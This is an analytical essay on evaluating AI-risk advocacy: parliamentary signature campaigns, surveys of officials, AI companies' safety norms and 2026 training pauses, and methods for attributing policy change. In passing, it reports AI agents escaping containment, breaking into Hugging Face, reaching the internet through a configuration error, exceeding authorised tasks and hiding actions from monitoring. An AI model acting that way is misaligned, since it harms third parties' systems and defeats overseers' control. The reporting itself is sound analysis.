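| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | Supporting a referendum on the EU |
| Big Ask (Friends of the Earth) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | Signing a motion for a climate law |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | Signing open letters against net zero policies |
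| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | Accepting broad principles |
| Results UK | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 | Joining cross-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | Completing an online pledge |
| Greenpeace | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Not comparable | Pledging a vote |

lgonza considers Zero Hour the closest match, and ControlAI gained signatures about twice as fast. But ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, while Zero Hour's covers only Westminster. With Westminster alone, the rates are about 70 a year and 45. And if we count only MPs, who have more power than peers, ControlAI gained about 47 in 16 months and Zero Hour 192 in five and a half years. Both come to roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge was more than twice as fast by that measure.

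Zero Hour also had only one or two people working on Parliament, compared with ControlAI's three, so each brought in about as many signatures a year as each ControlAI staffer. However, Zero Hour had more than 75,000 registered supporters who could press their MPs.

The best argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. Before Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law, adopted a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press, the support of 61 per cent of the public and, within ten days, Boris Johnson's signature. By contrast, when ControlAI started, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to lgonza. If the signatures mean the same thing, matching an established climate campaign on such an unfamiliar subject is a considerable achievement.

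The campaigns' requests may not have been equally demanding. lgonza rates both Zero Hour's and ControlAI's as highly demanding, but an MP who backs a particular bill endorses every clause, whereas ControlAI asks her to support regulation that the government had already promised. The Big Ask gathered most of its names through an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that MPs can sign at almost no risk. The comparison also isn't independent, since lgonza took much of the data from ControlAI and let the group comment on a draft. Someone unconnected to these campaigns could ask several experienced parliamentary staff to rate how demanding each request was, without telling them which campaign had made it.

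A signature is also hard to interpret because the statement combines points about extinction, security and regulation. A parliamentarian who cares only about regulation can sign it, and so can one who is terrified of superintelligence. If ControlAI let people endorse each part separately, it would probably get fewer signatures for some parts but learn what its supporters believed.

Elections also reduce the number of signatories still in Parliament. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. A total used to describe Parliament's current views should exclude signatories who have left.

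### What decision-makers say in private

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He applied it to Eastern Europe before 1989, where many people disliked their governments but hid it, even from one another. Hardly anyone could tell how weak those governments were until people began to protest and others quickly joined them.

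If officials hide their fear of AI in the same way, trackers and signature counts will underestimate it for years and then jump. A jump like the one in September 2026 could mean that members changed their minds or that they stopped hiding what they already thought. Pressure can also make people overstate or understate their alarm. After voters turned against data centres, a Democrat might sound more alarmed about AI than he was, while a Republican who had heard the president call the risk a hoax might sound less alarmed than he was.

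When people may answer a question dishonestly, survey researchers can use a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a view without asking anyone to admit to it. Half the participants see four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI could cause human extinction". If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

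This method works badly for elites because there are too few of them. With 100 MPs, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the estimate would have a margin of error of almost 40 percentage points. Reducing that to five points would take about 6,000 participants, more than eleven times the membership of Congress. An ordinary anonymous survey is more precise, if officials trust whoever runs it. As a variant, Segerie suggests letting civil servants, policymakers and company insiders sign joint statements anonymously. Such a statement could reveal hidden concern, but nobody could tell what share of officials it represented.

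Evaluators of political campaigns often rely on interviews instead. Coffman and Reed describe two methods in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* (2009). The first is the bellwether interview. Bellwethers are influential people, such as legislators, senior aides, journalists and business leaders, whose work requires them to follow many political issues. At least half of them should have no special connection with the issue the evaluator is studying. When inviting them, evaluators say only that the interview is about policy in general.

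An interviewer studying beliefs about AI would begin by asking which issues are likely to get the government's attention in the next year. If the person doesn't mention AI, the interviewer records that and asks about technology, then AI, and finally loss of control. The earlier the person says something specific, the more prominent the issue is for them. They may also say more about their colleagues' views than about their own, which helps reveal concern that nobody expresses publicly.

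The Harvard Family Research Project developed the method and used it to study support for preschool education in California. It suits AI risk because it measures salience, which an ordinary survey misses. But 30 or 40 interviews can't establish percentages, and the interviewer has to decide whom to count as influential. People who follow politics closely may also repeat what they have read in the same newspapers. If ControlAI ran the interviews itself, many interviewees would guess the subject before the first question.

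Coffman and Reed's second method is the policymaker rating. Several people who know a legislature well rate how strongly each member supports the goal and how much influence she has, and they record how confident they are in those ratings. The influence rating captures a difference that signature counts miss, since they count a minister and a new backbencher equally. Suppose a minister scores 2 out of 5 for support and 5 for influence, while a backbencher scores 5 for support and 1 for influence. Their average support is 3.5, but it falls to 2.5 when weighted by influence.

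The raters are usually the campaigners, who have spent months with these MPs and want to believe they have made progress. A polite MP may seem more supportive than she is. Raters can guard against this by each scoring the MPs independently before comparing notes, and by predicting who will sign an amendment or speak in a debate. If half the MPs they rated as strong supporters do nothing when they have the chance, the raters should trust their ratings less.

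### Measures that check one another

The reader who revised Segerie's scale made it easier to measure. His eight levels separate stages that need different kinds of evidence, which the right-hand column of this table suggests:

| Level | Position on existential risk from AI | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has never heard of it | Bellwether interview |
| 1 | Knows the idea but not that serious people worry about it | Bellwether interview |
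| 2 | Knows that serious people think it a big problem | Interview or survey |
| 3 | Agrees privately | Anonymous survey |
| 4 | Has said so on the record | Dated statement in her own words |
| 5 | Has taken at least one step to reduce it | Bill, amendment or hearing |
| 6 | Pushes regularly, even at a cost | Repeated action against her party's or donors' wishes |
| 7 | Wins over other politicians | Colleagues who name her as their reason |

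Politicians won't always reach these levels in order. A politician who sponsors a bill as a favour to a colleague, without believing in the danger, would be at level 5 without having reached level 3. Recording private belief, public statements and actions separately would therefore be better than giving each politician a single level.

An evaluator could do this with a modest budget. She would first list, say, 300 legislators, senior officials and advisers, chosen for their jobs rather than their interest in AI. Each year she would send them all the same short anonymous survey, starting with an open question about priorities, and arrange bellwether interviews with about 30 of them. She would also log their public statements and what they did about AI in office, and have two people check a sample of any entries coded by an AI model. Someone outside the campaigns should run the exercise, starting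 before the next round of briefings.

The results would be most useful where they differed. If public statements multiplied while the anonymous answers stayed the same, politicians would probably be saying what was fashionable. If the anonymous answers showed growing concern and the public record didn't, many officials would be hiding their views, and a campaigner could do more by getting a few of them to speak together than by briefing new people. If concern rose in both but hardly any officials named AI among their priorities, as has happened with the public, they would agree with the campaigners but spend their time on other issues.

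## Whether norms among AI researchers and companies hold when they are costly

Even if a survey showed that every head of an AI company feared losing control of AI, we wouldn't know what any of them would do when caution meant falling behind a rival. That depends partly on the field's norms. AI researchers and companies have announced norms of caution since 2015, and for most of that time they gave up little by complying.

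### How a norm spreads

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes three stages in the life of a norm. First, a few advocates try to convince others that some behaviour is wrong. Many norms never reach the tipping point, but if the advocates win over enough people, the norm spreads rapidly, partly because the remaining people worry about their reputations. Eventually people follow the norm out of habit and nobody thinks to mention it.

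Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, relies on the stage when a norm spreads rapidly. Many recruits tell him they chose the company for some responsible practice, and he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. It could spread a norm to companies whose leaders don't believe in it, as long as the researchers those companies want to hire do.

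Nobody can observe a norm directly, but people who break one usually meet disapproval and feel obliged to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it had to use land mines in South Korea and would not have needed to without a norm against them. They also distinguish whether a norm exists from whether it changes behaviour, because a government can feel obliged to justify using land mines and still use them.

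A norm therefore counts as strong here if people keep it when doing so requires a large sacrifice, and criticise those who break it. A promise that requires no sacrifice can't meet this standard, however many people make it.

### From Puerto Rico to GPT-2

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and company founders to Puerto Rico, where they released an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Those who signed it risked little beyond some embarrassment, since many of their colleagues thought talk of dangerous AI was silly. Elon Musk then gave ten million dollars for such research, so the signatories got what they had called for largely without paying for it themselves.

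The Asilomar conference two years later produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, both signed. But the principles set no thresholds and made nobody responsible for checking compliance. Developers could also follow the one on self-improvement for years without giving anything up, because no AI system could do much AI research. By August 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI development work, so strict measures would now slow the company down.

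OpenAI tried a more demanding norm in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Many AI researchers criticized OpenAI for holding back and accused it of chasing publicity, which shows that the established norm was to publish work so that others could check it.

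Connor Leahy, now of ControlAI, was a student in Munich when he announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and to Buck Shlegeris, because he wanted to help establish a habit of caution before models became dangerous. But two American graduates released their own copy that August, and a year later Leahy co-founded a group that built large language models and released them openly.

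OpenAI has since published much less. It sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model itself, and in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Most leading American companies now routinely keep such details secret. But secrecy also protects their profits, so this is poor evidence that they would withhold something when doing so would lose them money.

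### Letters and policies, 2023 to 2025

Signatories of the March 2023 letter asked for an expensive pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk signed and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. According to Inc. Russia, Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

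Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, and compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The letter failed to create a norm of pausing among the companies, so the episode is not evidence of whether they would have kept one.

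In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing. Five weeks later OpenAI made a more demanding promise, to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

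In September 2023, Anthropic published the first detailed safety policy that promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have one. No other norm in the field had spread so fast among companies, but a promise to pause doesn't require a company to give anything up until one of its models is close to being too dangerous for its safeguards.

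In February 2026, with its models far more capable, Anthropic dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, it would no longer stop on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a company without a lead would also lose the most by pausing, so Anthropic removed the promise from the situation in which it would have been hardest to keep.

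Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, criticised Anthropic for the change, listing it with the company's deals for $500 billion in computing power among choices that seemed to contradict its concern about safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Amodei replied at length with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Like the American explanations about Korea, his reply suggests that he recognises a norm. But the criticism did Anthropic no visible commercial harm. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

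The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further than any of these policies. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, but not the heads of the leading AI companies, who had staked their businesses on developing superintelligence.

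The closest OpenAI has come to that position is a post of 30 November 2026, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. OpenAI itself would judge whether human control was being given up.

### Employees who signed, left or lost their jobs

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), but they didn't promise to slow down. Amodei and two other Anthropic founders signed.

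*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the list, shows that 267 of these people, or 24 per cent, withheld their names. According to The Hill, six of the 13 current and former employees who signed a 2024 letter about AI companies also withheld theirs. But the 2024 letter attacked the confidentiality agreements that stopped staff from criticising their employers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Publicly agreeing with an employer takes little courage, so the number of signatures is better evidence of how widely people shared the view than of what they would give up for it.

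The letter created common knowledge, because each of the 867 named signatories could see the others' names. It also gave companies an excuse by acknowledging that none of them could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Grace's game of two developers gives more reason for hope, since holding back can be the better choice for both. By early December, Congress was still discussing drafts and the companies' commitments were still voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

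Researchers give up far more by resigning than by signing a statement. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares in September. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, also spoke out that week. The Indian Express reports that both had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their departures show that some researchers will make sacrifices to act on their convictions, but they show less about the companies, which could replace the careful people they lost.

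Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, stayed at the company and said publicly that it still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. With a share offering weeks away, many people took this for a blunder or fear-based marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public statements don't settle it. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. If so, the dismissals have weakened the norm, whatever the reason for them.

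### Outside evaluators

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He said he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

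He proposed that governments and companies coordinate, within democracies and then globally. He also made one promise that Anthropic could keep alone, to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Such access could lead to embarrassing reports or leaked trade secrets, so a company risks more by granting it than by signing a statement.

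Anthropic made a poor first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie. Anthropic then gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request the removal of only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. In November METR reported that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models nearly twice as fast.

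OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November, but promised them much less. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also by thezvi, points out that these are short pilot projects, that evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages, and that OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which is the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. METR will examine misbehaviour in a single large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its promises under the White House accord on AI safety and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. All three of the dismissed researchers called this a retreat.

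The difference matters because outsiders do find weaknesses. Earlier in 2026, METR and the research group Redwood reviewed OpenAI's systems and found several, including a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

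By December, Anthropic had kept much of a demanding promise, and OpenAI had kept a small part of the same one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the same blogger, argues more harshly that neither company provides the full access its leader promised. The promise gave critics a public standard they could measure both companies against, which the Asilomar principles did not.

### Four decisions to hold back

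Between August and November 2026 the two companies stopped or delayed work on their best models four times:

| | What the company held back | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, August** | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned run |
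| **OpenAI, September** | Training of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days |
| **OpenAI, September** | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Shelved |
| **Anthropic, November** | Pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

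Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's stricter security rules caused "significant costs and delays" to its research, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Brockman said OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In the November post, the company claimed that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". No outsider has estimated that cost, and the pause lasted 11 days, which is short even for this industry.

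Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues and moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow. But its smaller-scale research continued, which made up for some of the lost time.

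Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. This is the closest the company has come to following the Asilomar principle on self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* points out that the wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

Neither company stopped selling new models altogether. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), before pausing further general releases. Altman had said in September that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

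### A norm, or some other reason to stop

OpenAI's training pauses look mostly like responses to incidents. Its agents had escaped twice, and any company would stop agents that kept breaking into other people's systems. In September OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's account, which covers containment and monitoring but includes little about whether the models had become more trustworthy.

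OpenAI also had a legal reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a company that sold a model after its own tests had shown the problem would be in a weak position in court. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and each of them is a possible plaintiff or witness. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and a Senate subcommittee was looking into the break-in.

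Legal risk explains Anthropic's delay less well. During pretraining, a model mainly learns to predict data and doesn't use other people's computers, so postponing pretraining does little to prevent lawsuits in the near term. Lawyers would also be unlikely to recommend letting METR publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, since those findings could become evidence against the company.

Within days of Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was a poor choice to set the pace for everyone because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The September essay came before the sale and may have attracted investors. But Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced the pretraining delay 11 days later, too late to impress buyers in the offering or raise its price. The shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day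 of the announcement. Other news also moved them, but investors evidently didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, so losing six weeks may have been less of a sacrifice than it seems.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which removes the simplest commercial explanation for its own pauses. Both companies could still gain from a reputation for care if it helps them hire researchers or win over regulators. Amodei's account of how responsible practices spread depends on this kind of benefit, so a pause that serves a company's interests could still reflect a norm.

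Anthropic's delay is therefore the best evidence of a norm at work, but it is only one case, and it came while Congress, reporters and METR were watching. Evidence for the other half of the test, that people criticise those who don't comply, looks weak. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The industry criticism it reports was aimed at Amodei for wanting legal limits, much as researchers once criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2. The releases don't prove that Google neglected safety, but if pausing were an established norm, we would expect people to demand that Google explain them.

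### What would distinguish them

Anthropic faces a useful test in January 2027. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. If Anthropic publishes its criteria beforehand, METR reports that the company hasn't met them, and the company waits while Google moves ahead, no incident or share offering would explain the decision to wait. If Anthropic starts on schedule and says only that it is satisfied, outsiders will learn very little.

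A company that follows a norm should also respond when an accident happens at another company. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A company worried only about its own liability would check its systems for the same fault and carry on, whereas one that accepted the norm would delay a risky training run until it could show that its models were under control. The responses of Google, Meta and xAI are better evidence of this than OpenAI's, because OpenAI had to react.

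How companies respond to bad news may be the clearest sign of whether these norms hold. OpenAI and Transluce, one of the four evaluators, intend to begin a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. If the current evaluators publish something damaging and OpenAI still widens their access, it will be keeping the norm even when doing so hurts the company. If it narrows their access or dismisses more of the staff who talk to them, the legal explanation will look stronger.

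OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time. It did so even though the numbers are commercially sensitive, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If its rivals published the same figures, each company could see whether the others were slowing down, and a company that sped up would find it harder to claim that it had no choice.

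## How to tell a campaign's effect from other causes

When Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, he said he had changed his mind because of the speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners were not responsible for either, though groups that had spent years asking for a slowdown could have claimed some of the credit. A funder deciding whether to pay for more briefings needs to know what would have happened without the earlier ones, and nobody can observe that directly.

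### Why advocacy is harder to evaluate than bed nets

Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, contrasts his kind of work with malaria prevention. Everyone agrees that a malaria programme should count malaria cases, and if the bed nets work well, the people handing them out will probably notice. A group that slightly lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe sees no comparable effect, and people disagree about what it should look for. Green-Lowe suggests that funders consider evidence such as meetings with politicians, endorsements in congressional press releases and edits to bills. Edits are probably the most informative, because an evaluator can compare the wording a group proposed with the wording that ended up in the bill.

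Several groups usually campaign at the same time. De Simone's *A future worth fighting for* recounts how PauseAI US brought dozens of citizens from 18 states to meet their representatives in April 2026. That month, Alon Torres updated a briefing kit for advocates that drew on more than 140 congressional briefings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to reach the public through social media influencers, and a viral video in which Bernie Sanders discussed superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a safety advocate. A senator who changed her mind that summer could have come across all of these.

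Segerie quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who says that years of "semi-invisible" work went into many recent policy successes. He thinks such work is hard to attribute partly because officials find several groups more convincing than one. Suppose an official acts after five groups give her the same warning, but would not have acted if only four had. Each group can truthfully say that its work was necessary, and a funder who added up their claims would count one decision five times.

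Opponents also respond. Corporations and their trade groups made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most lobbyists on AI, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen reported in Sludge (2026). In 2024, reporters in Washington credited a loose coalition led by IBM and Meta with getting some lawmakers to tone down their warnings. If a campaigner had persuaded those lawmakers the year before, an evaluator who looked only at the end of 2024 would have missed the campaigner's effect. Money affects legislators too. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the two biggest AI political committees had put at least $44 million into 40 congressional candidates by the end of June 2026.

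Success is also rare and slow. If a good group has a 5 per cent chance each year of getting a major law passed, and a poor one has a 1 per cent chance, then the chance of no law after five years is 77 per cent for the good group and 95 per cent for the poor one. A funder who sees no law after five years has learned very little about which kind of group it is funding.

Most of the available evidence comes from the campaigners. Green-Lowe wrote that his organisation was doing extremely important work and doing it well, in a post asking for donations to keep it open beyond the next 30 days. He may have been right, but someone raising money to keep an organisation open can't easily publish the opposite conclusion.

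Teles and Schmitt (2011) conclude in *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy*, an essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, that the tools for evaluating services are almost useless for advocacy. Politics changes abruptly, so an effort that seems to be failing may succeed, and a promising one may collapse. They consider evaluation trained judgement that depends on knowing the politics well. They also advise funders to judge all their grants together, which helps when successes are rare. A funder with 20 groups like those in the example would expect five laws in five years if the groups were good and one if they were poor.

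Professional evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that they agreed the task was difficult but had methods besides randomised trials. *Evaluation of public policy advocacy* (2014) gives an example from Tanzania, where researchers systematically evaluated a programme that helped businesses lobby the government. But Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, found that few evaluators had much experience with advocacy.

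### Contribution analysis and process tracing

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes that can't be tested with a control group. An evaluator using this method writes down each step by which the programme is supposed to work, and what else could cause that step. She gathers evidence on every step and writes an account of what the programme probably contributed. She then collects more evidence on the weakest parts of that account and revises it.

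To evaluate a campaign of briefings, an evaluator would check whether the members who met the campaigners came to believe in the danger, whether they then spoke about it, and whether anyone acted on what they said. If briefed members spoke out only after a break-in that every newspaper covered, she would look for evidence that the break-in can't explain, such as a remark one of them made the year before. At best, she can conclude that the briefings contributed, but not how much. The method also leaves room for wishful thinking, because someone who believes in a campaign can usually find some evidence for every step.

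Process tracing is stricter about what each piece of evidence can prove. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described several kinds of test in 1997, and two matter most here. A claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing doesn't prove much. Someone suspected of a murder in Leeds can be ruled out if he wasn't there that day, but hundreds of thousands of innocent people were there too. Passing a smoking-gun test nearly proves a claim, but failing it barely weakens the claim. Few murderers are caught holding a smoking gun, so not finding the suspect with one hardly clears him.

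Some invented probabilities show the difference. Both rows start from a 50 per cent chance that a campaign had an effect:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the campaign had an effect | Chance if it had none | Probability of an effect if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hoop** | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| **Smoking gun** | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

The evaluator has to estimate these chances before she looks at the evidence. Otherwise she will be tempted to treat whatever she finds as strong proof and whatever she doesn't find as unimportant.

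### Rival explanations for September 2026

Dozens of members of Congress called for action on AI within days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Campaigners had been briefing Congress for years. Their work might have prepared members to understand the warning, or members might have reacted in the same way without it. The events could have triggered the reaction in either case, so the timing alone can't tell us whether the briefings mattered. Each explanation predicts different traces:

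| | If briefings prepared the shift | If the incidents and the resignation were enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Who spoke first** | Briefed members, sooner and more often than similar colleagues | Briefed and unbriefed members about equally |
| **Earlier remarks** | Some about loss of control before July | Few or none before July |
| **Vocabulary** | Phrases and examples from the briefings | Coxon's words and details from the news |
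| **Bills** | Drafts that members had already discussed with advocates | New bills, or old ones with other origins |
| **First questions** | Which policy to choose | What the danger is and how soon it will come |

The row on who spoke first provides a hoop test for the briefings. If briefed members spoke no sooner than similar colleagues, the briefings probably did little to prepare them, unless those colleagues had learned from the briefed members. A smoking gun might be an aide's memo from before July that cited a briefing and recommended what to do if AI agents escaped.

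Nobody outside the campaigns can currently run the hoop test. ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff on extinction risk since mid-2025, but its account doesn't include their names or the dates and results of individual briefings. Even if every briefing was with a different member, ControlAI reached only about a fifth of Congress. It reached far fewer members if many briefings were with staff or the same office.

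With a list of names, an evaluator could compare briefed and unbriefed members, but could reliably detect only a large difference. Suppose 100 members were briefed and 10 per cent of the others called for action that week. About 22 per cent of the briefed members would need to have called for action for the evaluator to reliably detect a difference. She would also need to compare members who sit on similar committees and have made similar statements in the past, because those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably already more interested in it.

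Some members were concerned before Coxon resigned. Sanders had made the video with Ladish by April, which was also before the Hugging Face break-in. Representative Greg Casar joined Sanders in proposing a ban on superintelligence the week before the resignation, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* credits Yudkowsky and Soares's book with convincing Casar. This is the best public evidence that advocates prepared anyone, but it concerns a book, which Casar could have read without a briefing. They also proposed the ban after the break-in, so we would need dated remarks from Casar before July to separate the book's effect from that of the news.

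Ted Lieu's kill-switch bill is weaker evidence of the campaigners' influence. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* dates the bill to 23 July, well before the resignation. Lieu's press release that day cited the break-in and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". A bill so soon after an incident suggests that someone already had the idea or even a draft. But Lieu had signed a statement on extinction from AI before ControlAI started briefing legislators, so its work isn't needed to explain why he was ready to act.

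Other drafts had different origins. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were preparing a long proposal on federal AI rules. Semafor expected it to meet some of Sam Altman's goals (*AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*), and Altman was visiting congressional leaders that week. So an old draft revived in September could owe as much to a company's lobbying as to warnings about extinction. Most of the proposals that September were for testing, oversight or kill switches. ControlAI opposes policies that don't deal with extinction, so we would expect different proposals if its briefings had been the main influence.

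The vocabulary is hard to interpret because Coxon's own post referred to "self-improving superintelligence". After 8 September, a member could have picked up the term from him, from a campaigner or from the news. thezvi quotes a commentator who watched a later Senate hearing on rogue AI and was surprised that most senators clearly understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement". But by then senators had had at least two weeks to prepare, and Sanders had arranged a private briefing with experts in the meantime. Torres's kit, last updated in April, includes memorable phrases and analogies to use in meetings. Finding unusual ones in members' speeches from May or June would be much stronger evidence of a campaign's effect than hearing a technical term in a hearing after the resignation.

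The questions members of Congress asked suggest that events influenced them more than the campaign did. Nate Soares went to Washington after the resignation to meet one representative, and about six came, asking things like "How much time do we have?" Soares thought they were asking for the first time. His impression deserves some weight because he and his colleagues had been talking to officials since 2023 and had reason to credit their own work. It also matches Sam Silverman's remark that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. But neither man surveyed Congress, and a member hearing from a researcher for the first time could still have met a campaigner before.

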